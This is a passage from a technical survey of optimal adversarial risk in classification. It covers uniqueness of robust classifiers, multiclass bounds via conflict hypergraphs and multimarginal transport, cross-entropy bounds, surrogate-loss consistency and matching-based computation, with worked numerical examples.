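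Equivalent classifiers can differ in accuracy too. Frank considers a class with a density of 1/5 on [−1/4, 1/4], surrounded by a class with a density of 3/5 on the rest of [−1, 1]. At ε = 1/8 it is optimal to assign everything to the outer class, but the labels between −1/8 and 1/8 have no effect on the adversarial risk. Giving that stretch to the inner class halves the ordinary error from 0.10 to 0.05. (Frank's formula puts the difference at 1/5, which is impossible, because the inner class has only a tenth of the mass.)

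Uniqueness also affects training. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, for data with a density, driving the adversarial version of a convex loss to its minimum guarantees an adversarial risk of R* if and only if the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The guarantee fails in the ball example, which has two optimal classifiers that are not equivalent.

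Frank's results are for the hard ε-ball, mostly on the line, and she leaves uniqueness in higher dimensions largely open. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove uniqueness in any dimension for a different attacker, whose cost grows with the distance moved. They need uniqueness to prove central limit theorems for the risk on sampled data. If the classes have densities and connected supports, and the cost is continuous and strictly convex and grows faster than linearly at large distances, the optimal attack is unique. With two classes, the optimal soft classifier is also unique, unless the optimal plan pairs all the mass of both classes.

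These conditions exclude the hard ε-ball, whose cost is 0 up to distance ε and infinite beyond it. Kim and Kwon avoid this cost because its jump at ε can make the optimal risk jump too. For instance, two points of different classes exactly 2ε apart have R* = 1/2, but moving them any farther apart lowers R* to 0.

The uniqueness theorem does not extend to the hard ball under the same assumptions about the data. In the fourth example in the table, both classes have densities and fill the whole interval, and some mass stays unpaired at ε = 0.2, yet a range of thresholds is optimal. The optimal attack is not unique either, as the two attacks on the equal-width Gaussians show. Kim and Kwon suggest the cost (d/ε)^p with p > 1 as a smoother substitute. This cost approaches the hard ball as p grows, but uniqueness, which holds for each finite p, can fail in the limit.

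## What changes with more than two classes?

With two classes, R* depends only on which pairs of points the attacker can move to the same point. With three or more, it also depends on which larger groups the attacker can move to the same point. A soft classifier, which assigns a probability to each class, can then do better than every deterministic one.

As before, the loss of a soft classifier is the probability of a wrong label at the worst point within the budget. In this section, R* is the minimum over all soft classifiers and R*_det is the minimum over deterministic ones. With two classes they are equal, by the earlier rounding argument.

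### Three points in a triangle

Suppose three equally likely classes are single points at the corners of a triangle with side length 1 under ℓ2. The balls of radius ε around any two corners meet once ε reaches 0.5, but all three balls share a point only once ε reaches 1/√3 (about 0.577), the distance from each corner to the centre.

| Budget ε | R*_det | R* |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| from 0.5 to just under 0.577 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
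| 0.577 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, each pair of corners conflicts, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three and does no better than a constant label.

A soft classifier can give each of the two classes a probability of 1/2 wherever two balls overlap, and give each ball's class a probability of 1 in the rest of that ball. The attacker then can't push the probability of the right label below 1/2.

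No soft classifier does better. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that the three corners get the correct label under the worst attack. The classifier's probabilities at the midpoint of the first two corners add up to 1, so q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Adding the three inequalities gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the average is at most 1/2. If the attacker can move points a distance of 0.577 or more, it can move all three corners to the centre, so q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 and the average is at most 1/3.

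The same pairs conflict at ε = 0.55 and ε = 0.6, but R* rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Any method that uses only which pairs conflict must therefore get at least one of these two values wrong.

These values assume that the attacker knows the classifier's probabilities but does not see its random draw. An attacker who saw the draw would face a deterministic classifier and could force an error of 2/3. If the classifier draws again for each query, an attacker who can make ten attempts, each with a 1/2 chance of success, has a greater than 99.9% chance of causing at least one error.

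The attacker has to randomise too. The best attack in the middle row sends half of each corner's mass to each of the two adjacent midpoints, so every midpoint holds equal mass from two classes. If all the mass at a corner had to move together, the attacker could bring the mass from only two corners to the same point, which would guarantee an error of just 1/3.

With deterministic classifiers, the order of play now matters. A defender who moves first errs with probability 2/3, while one who sees the attacked distributions first can reduce this to 1/2. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) shows that no deterministic classifier can be part of an equilibrium in this example. It also proves that with soft classifiers, the order of play does not affect the value for any number of classes. Dai, Ding and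 colleagues (2023) independently found the same three-point example in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*.

Both groups also allow unequal frequencies. Let w be the frequency of the commonest class. In the middle row R*_det is 1 − w, while R* is the smaller of 1 − w and 1/2. With frequencies of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, randomising lowers the risk from 0.6 to 0.5. Once one class makes up at least half of the data, always guessing that class is optimal and randomising gains nothing. (Dai and colleagues print the larger of w and 1/2 as the lowest loss, but it is the highest accuracy.)

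### A linear program over groups in conflict

Dai and colleagues extend the reasoning to any finite dataset. They replace the graph of conflicting pairs with a conflict hypergraph, in which a hyperedge may join more than two points. A set of points forms a hyperedge if its points all belong to different classes and the attacker can move them all to one place. With K classes, no hyperedge has more than K points. Each point on its own also counts as a hyperedge.

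Let p_v be the weight of point v in the dataset, and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. Then

1 − R* = max Σ p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are linear in q. Every classifier satisfies the constraints because its probabilities add up to 1 at the place where the points of e can meet.

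Conversely, for any q that satisfies these constraints, some classifier achieves it. At each place x′, this classifier gives class i the largest q_v of any class-i point that the attacker can move there. The points that supply these values can all reach x′ and belong to different classes, so they form a hyperedge and their values sum to at most 1. The remaining probability can go to any class.

With two classes, the program has a solution in which every value is 0 or 1, and the points with value 1 are those outside a smallest vertex cover. With more classes, such a solution may not exist. In the triangle at ε = 0.55, for example, the only solution assigns 1/2 to every corner.

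The dual program describes the attack. It assigns a weight z_e to each hyperedge:

1 − R* = min Σ z_e, subject to z_e ≥ 0 and Σ_{e containing v} z_e ≥ p_v for every point v.

The attacker chooses a meeting place for each hyperedge and sends up to z_e of mass there from each of the hyperedge's points. A classifier can label at most z_e of the mass there correctly, however many classes meet there. The attacker therefore wants to cover all the points with as little total weight as possible. At ε = 0.55, the best cover of the triangle puts 1/6 on each pair, for a total of 1/2. At ε = 0.6, it puts 1/3 on the whole triangle, for a total of 1/3.

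A cover may put more weight on a point than the point itself has. Dai and colleagues note that if any optimal cover does this, every optimal classifier has q_v = 0 at that point. In the triangle at ε = 0.55 with frequencies of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, one optimal cover puts 0.35 on the pair of the first two classes and 0.25 on the pair of the first and third. This covers both rarer classes more than it has to, so every optimal classifier has q_v = 0 for both.

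An attacker can sometimes do better with pairs than with larger groups. For example, we can add a point 1.1 units straight outwards from each corner of the triangle at ε = 0.6. The corners have classes A, B and C, and their outer points have classes C, A and B, respectively, so each outer point is in conflict only with its own corner. If the attacker brings the three corners together, the outer points stay alone, and a classifier can get four of the six points right. If the attacker instead pairs each corner with its outer point, there are only three groups, so no classifier can get more than three points right. Pairing is therefore the optimal attack, and R* = 1/2.

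### Transport with many marginals

García Trillos and colleagues cover distributions of any kind, including those with densities. Let μ_i be the distribution of class i, scaled so that its total mass is the frequency of the class. Multimarginal transport joins several distributions through a plan that matches points in groups instead of pairs.

Here a plan consists of a measure π_A for every nonempty set A of classes, which describes groups with one point from each class in A. The cost c_A of bringing a group together is 0 if the attacker can move all its points to one place, and infinite otherwise. The problem is then

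1 − R* = min Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where the groups containing a class-i point must together use up exactly μ_i. A group costs one unit per unit of mass, regardless of how many classes it contains, so the attacker saves by forming larger groups wherever the leftover points allow it.

With two equally likely classes, the matched pairs have a group mass of ½ (1 − D_ε), and the unmatched points of both classes contribute D_ε. The total is ½ (1 + D_ε), which agrees with the earlier formula for R*.

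The groups differ in size, but the standard multimarginal problem has one joint distribution with a fixed number of coordinates. García Trillos and colleagues therefore add a filler element to mark empty places. Each of the K coordinates is a data point with probability 1/2 and the filler otherwise. The cost of a K-tuple is the highest accuracy any classifier can reach under attack on the tuple's data points, each given mass 1/K. The lowest total cost is (1 − R*)/2.

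In the triangle at ε = 0.55, one optimal plan contains all three corners, in random order, half of the time and three fillers otherwise. The three corners have a cost of 1/2 and the three fillers a cost of 0, so the total cost is 1/4, which matches R* = 1/2. The attacker's problem therefore splits into small problems with at most K points each. With only two classes, the filler is unnecessary.

### The barycentre as a plan of attack

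The third formulation starts from the attacked data. Suppose the attacker turns each μ_i into μ̃_i without moving any mass further than ε. The best classifier then chooses the class with the most mass at every place, so its accuracy is the total mass of the upper envelope of the classes. Let λ be any measure that is at least as large as every μ̃_i everywhere. The envelope is the smallest such measure, and therefore

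1 − R* = min λ(X), subject to λ ≥ μ̃_i for every class i,

where λ(X) is the total mass of λ and the minimum runs over λ and all attacks within the budget.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a distribution that minimizes the total cost of transporting several given distributions onto it. In the generalized version, the mass of λ is not fixed, and each class has to cover only part of it. The attacker tries to make the classes overlap so that λ has as little mass as possible. If K equally likely classes coincide completely, λ has mass 1/K, which is the accuracy of guessing.

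Slicing the pile into layers recovers the groups of the transport plan. Suppose three classes have masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at one place. The lowest layer, of mass 0.2, contains all three classes. The next, of mass 0.1, contains the first two, and the top, of mass 0.2, contains only the first. The layers add up to 0.5, the largest mass. Tracing each layer back to the original inputs gives groups that the attacker can bring together.

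An attack needs only one destination for each group of points it brings together. An optimal attack on a finite dataset therefore needs only finitely many destinations, at most one for each possible group.

### Reading a classifier from the potentials

The dual of the transport problem has one potential g_i for each class:

1 − R* = sup Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i, subject to Σ_{i in A} g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A

for every set A of classes and every choice of one point x_i from each class in A. When the points cannot meet, c_A is infinite and the constraint is empty. When they can, their potentials must add up to at most 1. This is the linear program of Dai and colleagues again, with g_i(x) in the role of q_v.

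For two classes, setting g₁ = g and g₀ = 1 − f turns the constraint g₀(x) + g₁(y) ≤ 1 into the earlier condition that g(y) ≤ f(x) for every pair in conflict.

An optimal set of potentials gives the classifier

f_i(x′) = max{ 0, sup over x in class i of [ g_i(x) − c(x, x′) ] },

where f_i(x′) is the probability of class i at x′, and c is 0 up to distance ε and infinite beyond it. In words, the probability is the largest potential of any class-i point within ε of x′, or 0 if there is no such point or all the potentials are negative. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, any class can have the remainder.

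García Trillos and colleagues first published this formula with the cut-off at 0 applied before subtracting the cost, which gives minus infinity wherever no class-i point is in reach. Their correction applies the cut-off last. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) use the corrected form and warn that the result may not be measurable for a discontinuous cost, such as the one for a hard budget. This problem does not arise for finite datasets. Kim and Kwon cite later work showing that an optimal soft classifier and an optimal attack exist under mild conditions on the cost.

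### Balls and boxes

Under ℓ2, an adversary can move a group of points to the same location when some ball of radius ε contains all of them. Dai and colleagues find the smallest such ball from the pairwise distances alone. For m points that are all 1 apart, its radius is √((m − 1)/(2m)), which is 0.5 for two points and 0.577 for three.

R* can also jump for larger groups of points, as it does for two points exactly 2ε apart. In Kim and Kwon's example, three ℓ1 balls have only the origin in common. If one centre moves outwards by any amount, its ball no longer touches the other two, and R* drops from 2/3 to 1/3 when the classes are equally likely.

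Under ℓ∞, every ball is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a point. Each box spans an interval in each coordinate. Since every two of these intervals overlap, the rightmost left end is no further right than the leftmost right end, so any value between these ends lies in all the intervals. Picking such a value in each coordinate gives a point in all the boxes. Points of different classes therefore form a hyperedge exactly when every two of them are at most 2ε apart, and the gap in the triangle example disappears.

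Pairwise distances between points are then enough to determine R*, but the conflict costs between pairs of classes are not. Suppose each of three classes has two points, and all six points have equal weight. The points may form two separate triangles, each containing one mutually conflicting point from each class, or a ring in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, in which only neighbours conflict. The conflict cost between any two classes is 0 in both arrangements, but R* is 2/3 for the triangles and 1/2 for the ring.

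Randomising can still help under ℓ∞. At ε = 1, consider the points (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), with classes A, B, A, B and C. These five points form a ring, and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A sixth point, far away and of class C, makes the classes equally frequent. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two points of the ring, which gives R*_det = 1/2. A soft classifier can label each point of the ring correctly with probability 1/2, which gives R* = 2.5/6, or about 0.417.

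Boxes do not make it easy to find the best deterministic classifier either. The task is to find the heaviest set of points with no two in conflict, which Dai and colleagues note is NP-hard for general graphs. With enough dimensions, boxes can produce any finite graph. One way is to give each pair that should not conflict its own coordinate, in which those two points are 3ε apart and all the others lie halfway between them.

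### How much can randomisation gain?

Graph theory gives an exact answer to when randomisation can help on a finite set of points. By a theorem that Václav Chvátal published in 1975, R* equals R*_det for every choice of weights exactly when two conditions hold:

- Points that conflict in pairs can always meet in one place.
- The conflict graph is perfect. This means that it contains no ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points in which only neighbours conflict, and no such ring appears when conflicts and non-conflicts trade places.

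Two classes always satisfy both conditions. The ℓ2 triangle violates the first, and the ring of five violates the second. In 2025, Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues also took a graph-theoretic approach to randomisation with several classes.

The possible gain from using a soft classifier instead of a deterministic one grows with the number of classes, K, but is limited. Let a be the accuracy of the best soft classifier under attack. The two classes that contribute most to a together account for at least 2a/K. For those two classes alone, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as the soft one. The best deterministic accuracy is therefore at least 2a/K.

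Ten equally likely classes can reach this limit if each is a single point and every two points are 1 apart in ℓ2 distance. From ε = 0.5 onwards, a deterministic classifier can protect only one class, so R*_det = 0.9. A soft classifier has a risk of 0.5 until ε = 0.577, when an adversary can move three points to the same place. Its risk then rises to 2/3, to 3/4 at ε = 0.612, and in further steps to 0.9 at ε = 0.671. A soft classifier can therefore lower the risk by as much as 0.4, but only in the narrow range of ε from 0.5 to 0.577.

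Classes that are spread out show a similar pattern. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three round Gaussians in the plane, with means at a distance of 3 from the origin. If each class were a single point at its mean, randomising would help for budgets between about 2.6 and 3. In the experiment, the better of a three-sector deterministic classifier and a constant label matched the optimum at small budgets, but fell behind after ε = 2.5 when the variance was 0.05 and after ε = 2.3 when it was 0.5. The comparison does not isolate the gain from randomising, since some other deterministic classifier might have done better. On standard image datasets, Dai and colleagues expect little difference between soft and deterministic classifiers at the budgets people normally use.

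Random labels can be undesirable in critical decisions because the same input may get different answers. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes fixing a set of random draws in advance and taking the majority vote of the resulting predictions, which makes the classifier deterministic. With enough draws, its adversarial loss is closely related to that of the randomised classifier. But the vote cannot preserve the gain from randomising in the triangle example, where every deterministic classifier has a risk of at least 2/3. A majority vote is reliable only when the right label has a probability clearly above 1/2, and no classifier can give both classes such a high probability at the midpoints of the triangle.

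## What changes when the loss or the attacker's limit is graded?

People rarely train neural networks on the 0-1 loss, because it is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction. They usually use cross-entropy, which equals −ln q when the classifier gives the right class probability q. This loss is much larger for a confident error than for a hesitant one, and it is infinite when the right class gets probability 0.

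In the six-point example at ε = 1, the best classifier for 0-1 loss gives up the class-B point at 1.5, which conflicts with the class-A points at 0 and 3. Under attack, this classifier gives the correct class probability 0 at 1.5 and probability 1 at the other five points, so its adversarial risk is 1/6 but its cross-entropy is infinite.

Let q instead be the probability that 1.5 gets its right label under the worst attack. Each neighbour can then get at most 1 − q, so the mean cross-entropy over the six points is at least

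−(1/6) [ ln q + 2 ln(1 − q) ].

The mean loss is smallest at q = 1/3, where the neighbours get 2/3 each and the loss is about 0.318. Since −ln q is never less than 1 − q, R* is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, but here it is only 0.167, about half the true minimum.

### The same conflicts with a different objective

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extend this calculation to any finite dataset with two classes. If point v has weight p_v, the lowest possible cross-entropy is

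min Σ −p_v ln q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair.

The constraints are the same as for 0-1 loss, but the objective is different. The program is convex, and its minimum is the graph entropy, which Körner introduced in 1973 for a coding problem.

The solution divides the points into groups and gives each point's own class a probability equal to that class's share of the group's weight. For example, the points 0, 1.5 and 3 form one group, with two thirds of its weight in class A. If the classifier picks the more probable class at every location, and always the same class in a tie, its adversarial risk is exactly R*. So with two classes and finite data, an exact minimiser of cross-entropy also solves the 0-1 problem.

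If a share η of the mass at some location belongs to class 1 after an attack, the best predicted probability of class 1 there is η, and its expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). By a minimax theorem that Frank and Niles-Weed use, the lowest cross-entropy under attack equals the highest average entropy that an attack within the budget can create.

In the example, moving 1.5 and 3 to the same place creates one tie and gives an average entropy of 0.231. The attacker can raise this to 0.318 by sending half of the mass at 1.5 towards each neighbour, so that both meeting places hold two parts of class A to one part of class B. Both attacks are optimal for 0-1 loss, but only the second is optimal for cross-entropy. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves that an attack that is optimal for such a training loss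 is always optimal for 0-1 loss too.

The shape of the entropy curve gives a two-sided estimate for two classes:

2 ln 2 · R* ≤ lowest cross-entropy ≤ H(R*).

The lower bound holds because H is concave, so it lies above the straight lines joining its peak to its two zeros. The upper bound is Jensen's inequality. For R* = 1/6, the range is 0.231 to 0.451. The bounds are equal at R* = 0 and also at R* = 1/2, where the cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.693.

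For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the attack that shifts each class by a fixed vector is optimal for both losses, since the worst move against a linear score is the same for every decreasing loss. With means −1 and 1 and variance 1, a budget of 0.5 raises the lowest cross-entropy from 0.356 to 0.582. The boundary stays at 0, but the best probability for class 1 at x changes from 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) to 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The classifier keeps its labels and becomes less confident in them. (The paper prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would favour the wrong class.)

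Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the bound for pairs of image classes, with 5,000 training images per class and an ℓ2 attacker. For the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0 up to a budget of about 3. For a pair of classes in CIFAR-10, it is 0 up to about 4. They then trained a ResNet-18 network on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

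| Cross-entropy on Fashion-MNIST training images | ε = 4.6 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training with ordinary labels | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

The soft labels are the optimal probabilities q_v, so the network learns to be unsure about images in conflict. At large budgets the optimum can give the true class a probability below 1/2, as it does at a budget of 1.5 in the example, so the experimenters set a minimum for that probability. AutoAttack may miss the worst point in a ball, so the true gaps may be larger than those in the table.

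### More classes and losses in between

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the duality to any number of classes and to general convex losses. For cross-entropy with a hard budget, the constraints are the same as in the 0-1 problem. In the triangle with side 1, every corner gets 1/2 at ε = 0.55, so the lowest cross-entropy is ln 2. It jumps to ln 3, or about 1.10, once the attacker can move all three corners to a common point.

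An optimal classifier has the form

f_i(x′) = exp(s_i(x′)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x′)), with s_i(x′) = sup over x in class i of [ g_i(x) − c(x, x′) ],

where the g_i are optimal potentials and c is the attacker's cost of moving x to x′. This is the softmax function, which most networks use to turn scores into probabilities. With a hard budget, g_i(x) is ln q_v for the point at x, and exp(s_i(x′)) is the largest q_v of any class-i point within ε of x′. Softmax divides these values by their sum.

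The barycentre problem changes too. For 0-1 loss, the measure λ had to be at least as large as every attacked class μ̃_i. For cross-entropy, a penalty replaces this requirement:

lowest cross-entropy = 1 − min { λ(X) + Σ_i KL(μ̃_i | λ) },

where KL(μ̃_i | λ) is the integral of ln(dμ̃_i/dλ) over μ̃_i, and the minimum runs over λ and all attacks within the budget. For a fixed attack, the best λ is the sum of the attacked classes, which has mass 1. What remains on the right is the average entropy of the label, so with many classes the attacker still tries to make the label as uncertain as possible.

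A family of losses connects the two cases:

ℓ_α(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

At α = 0, this loss is 1 − q, the 0-1 loss of a soft classifier, and it tends to −ln q as α approaches 1. The three linked points show what happens for α between 0 and 1.

| α | Probability of the right label at 1.5 | At 0 and 3 | Mean loss over six points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.255 |
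| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.318 |

The loss at a given q rises with α, so a bound for a smaller α is also valid for cross-entropy (α = 1). This helps when the cross-entropy problem is hard to solve. García Trillos and García Trillos tested α = 0, 0.75 and 1 on 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. For large ℓ∞ budgets, their solver did not converge at α = 1, but α = 0.75 still gave a higher bound than 0-1 loss.

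To save time, they considered only groups of at most two or three classes. This made little difference at small budgets, but it can matter a great deal at large ones. If only pairs are considered, every point can be assigned probability 1/2, so the cross-entropy bound can never exceed 0.693. But the loss is at least 1.386 when the attacker can make four equally likely classes indistinguishable.

A second experiment used 20 points drawn from each of three round Gaussians in the plane, with variance 1 and centres at (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2). At ε = 1, the optimal classifiers for 0-1 loss and cross-entropy differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the boundaries between classes. There, the cross-entropy classifier tended to give a point's own label more weight.

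### When a nearly minimal loss still allows errors

A nearly minimal cross-entropy does not guarantee a nearly minimal adversarial risk, which matters because training doesn't reach an exact minimum. At ε = 1.75 in the six-point example, 8 and 11 conflict only with each other, so the cross-entropy optimum gives each point's correct label probability 1/2. Suppose a classifier instead gives class A probability 0.51 at 9.3 and 0.49 at 9.7, and is optimal elsewhere. The attacker can move either point to either location. It moves 8 to 9.7 and 11 to 9.3, which raises the mean cross-entropy by only 0.007. But if the classifier picks the more probable label, it now errs on both points, and its adversarial risk is 1/2 instead of 1/3. As the two probabilities approach 0.5, the excess cross-entropy approaches zero, but both errors remain.

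The general theory describes a two-class classifier by a score s, which is positive for class 1. It pays φ(s) on class-1 inputs and φ(−s) on class-0 inputs, for some decreasing function φ. Cross-entropy corresponds to φ(s) = ln(1 + e^(−s)). Such a surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that drives it to its minimum also drives the 0-1 risk to its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at 0. With an attacker, Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for all distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed then found the exact condition:

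inf over s of ½ [ φ(s) + φ(−s) ] < φ(0).

When the two classes are equally likely, some nonzero score must have a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss satisfies this, because the average of a convex function at s and −s is at least its value at 0.

The ρ-margin loss passes this test. It is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ, and stays at 0 for higher scores. If the classifier confidently assigns one label to the whole overlap between 8 and 11, the total loss on the two points is 1. If its score fluctuates around 0, the total is almost 2, so the loss penalises the extra error. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^(s−τ)) also passes for τ > 0, but fails at τ = 0 because φ(s) + φ(−s) is then 1 for every score. The drawback of such losses is that they are flat, or nearly flat, for badly misclassified inputs, so those inputs contribute little or no gradient during training.

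Convex losses are still consistent for some distributions. For data with densities, they are consistent exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Cross-entropy is therefore consistent for two Gaussians of equal width when the attacker's budget is less than half the distance between their means.

### From excess loss to excess risk

Consistency says nothing about speed, so Frank's 2025 paper bounds the excess adversarial risk in terms of the excess surrogate loss. The easiest case is R* = 0. Whenever the attacker can cause an error, it can reach a point where the loss is at least φ(0), so

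R_ε(f) ≤ (adversarial surrogate loss of f) / φ(0).

For cross-entropy φ(0) = ln 2, and a mean loss of 0.069 under the worst attack guarantees an adversarial risk of at most 0.10.

For losses that pass the consistency test, Frank proves a linear bound for every distribution. The excess adversarial risk is at most the excess surrogate loss times

(3 + √5)/2 · 1 / ( φ(0) − inf over s of ½ [ φ(s) + φ(−s) ] ).

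For the ρ-margin loss, this factor is about 5.2. An earlier bound that applies only to this loss has a factor of 1, so the general constant is probably not the best possible.

Convex losses also have a linear bound if, after an optimal attack for the surrogate loss, the share of class 1 differs from 1/2 by at least some a > 0 everywhere in the attacked data. For cross-entropy, the denominator above then becomes ln 2 − H(1/2 − a). In one of Frank's examples, the inputs lie on two intervals separated by at least 2ε, and class 1 makes up a quarter of the left interval and three quarters of the right one. The attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, so a = 1/4 and the factor is about 20.

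The condition has to hold after the attack, so checking the original data is not enough. If the two intervals touch, the original shares stay the same, but cross-entropy is no longer consistent because the optimal robust classifier is not unique at any positive budget. Frank leaves open which properties of the original data would rule out near-ties in general.

Frank's last bound covers convex losses whenever the optimal classifier is unique, even if the attacked data contain near-ties. It weakens as more of the attacked mass lies close to a tie, which happens for the equal-width Gaussians as ε approaches half the distance between the means. The bound is also far too loose to be practical. To guarantee an excess adversarial risk below 0.1, the cross-entropy would have to be within about 0.0008 of its minimum, even before counting the term for near-ties. Part of this looseness comes from a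 factor of 6 that she attributes to the method of proof.

### An attacker who pays by distance

Under a hard limit of ε, the attacker can move a point by 0.99ε without penalty but cannot move it by 1.01ε. A graded limit can instead allow any move from x to x′ but assign it a penalty c(x, x′), so that the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the penalty.

Take 0-1 loss, two equally likely classes, and the price d(x, x′)/τ. Bringing x and y together costs at least d(x, y)/τ in total, and this is worthwhile only if it is less than 1, the error it produces. The multiclass duality of García Trillos and colleagues then reduces to

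value of the game = ½ [ 1 − min over couplings of E min(1, d(X, Y)/τ) ].

The step in the cost c_ε has become a ramp, so close pairs now count for more than distant ones. In the six-point example with τ = 3.5, the attacker can still force errors on a third of the inputs by pairing 1.5 with 3 and 8 with 11. The penalty for moving these inputs is 0.214, which leaves a value of 0.119. Four fifths of this value comes from the closer pair. Because the value is an error rate minus a penalty, it is not directly comparable with R*.

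The power penalty (d/ε)^p that Kim and Kwon suggest for moving a point a distance d connects the two models. If an attacker brings together two points a distance d apart, the total penalty is smallest when they meet at the midpoint, where it is 2(d/(2ε))^p. With 0-1 loss, this is worthwhile for the attacker up to a distance of 2ε/2^(1/p), which is about 1.41ε for p = 2 and approaches the familiar 2ε as p grows.

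A graded penalty on the attacker also makes the optimal classifier smoother. Under a hard limit, its class probabilities can jump from one location to the next. García Trillos and García Trillos note that with cross-entropy loss and a penalty of d/τ for moving a point a distance d, no class probability changes by more than 1/τ per unit of distance.

### Training against a price

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a price to make adversarial training easier to analyse. They replace the loss ℓ at each input x by

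ℓ_γ(x) = sup over x′ of [ ℓ(x′) − γ c(x, x′) ],

where γ sets how expensive movement is. Duality links this to distributionally robust training, in which the attacker may replace the data distribution P₀ by any P within a transport cost ρ of it:

max over P with W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P₀[ℓ_γ] }.

Here W_c is the transport cost under the cost function c, so ρ limits the average cost of the attack. Pydi and Jog point out that this kind of duality does not carry over directly to a hard limit, because W∞ limits the greatest distance any point moves instead of an average.

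Penalising the attacker for distance, instead of setting a hard limit, can make the worst point easier to find. Finding the worst point within a distance ε of an input x is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With a penalty, the attacker maximises the loss at x′ minus γc(x, x′), where c(x, x′) = ½‖x − x′‖². If the loss is smooth and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L < γ, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the attacker's problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds. For large γ, the attacker moves x by roughly the gradient of the loss divided by γ. It therefore moves inputs furthest where the loss is steepest, whereas an attacker with a hard limit typically moves every input by the full ε.

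Sinha and colleagues prove that training under these conditions converges to a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex problems. Their implementation takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. But the proof requires smooth units instead of ReLUs, and it applies only when the penalty on the attacker's moves is high enough to keep them fairly small.

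The duality also gives a certificate for a particular network. For any γ, γρ + E_P₀[ℓ_γ] is an upper bound on the network's expected loss under every attack of average cost at most ρ. An attack with a hard ℓ2 budget of ε has a cost of at most ε²/2 on each input, so setting ρ = ε²/2 covers it too. The network's true adversarial cross-entropy therefore lies between the minimum over all classifiers and this certificate. The certificate becomes loose for larger budgets, because γ has to stay above L for the calculation to be reliable and the term γρ grows with the square of ε.

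## How are the bounds computed, and does a finite sample speak for the population?

On a dataset with two classes, finding R* is a matching problem that an ordinary computer can solve for thousands of images. With more classes, it becomes a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of classes, so researchers solve reduced versions. The result is the sample bound, the optimal adversarial risk on the dataset. It can be far below the population value, the optimal adversarial risk on the distribution that produced the data.

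### Matching two classes

With n points in each class, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute all n² distances between a point of class 0 and a point of class 1.
2. Mark every pair at most 2ε apart as a conflict.
3. Find the largest number m of conflicting pairs that have no point in common.
4. Report R* = m/(2n).

The third step can start from any set of separate conflicting pairs and add to it. The algorithm searches for a chain that starts at an unpaired point of one class, alternates between conflicts outside and inside the current pairing, and ends at an unpaired point of the other class. Swapping partners along the chain gives one more pair. In the six-point example just below ε = 4, the pairs are 0 with 1.5 and 8 with 11, which leaves 3 and 14 unpaired. When ε reaches 4, point 3 comes into conflict with 11, which creates the chain 3, 11, 8, 14. The algorithm then pairs 3 with 11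 and 8 with 14. When no such chain remains, the pairing is as large as possible.

Bhagoji and colleagues run this algorithm on 2,000 images per class, and Pydi and Jog run it on 5,000. With 5,000 colour images per class and 3,072 values per image, the first step takes about 77 billion operations, which a laptop can handle easily. The 25 million distances take up 200 megabytes at eight bytes each, and the list of conflicts takes up about 3 megabytes at one bit per pair.

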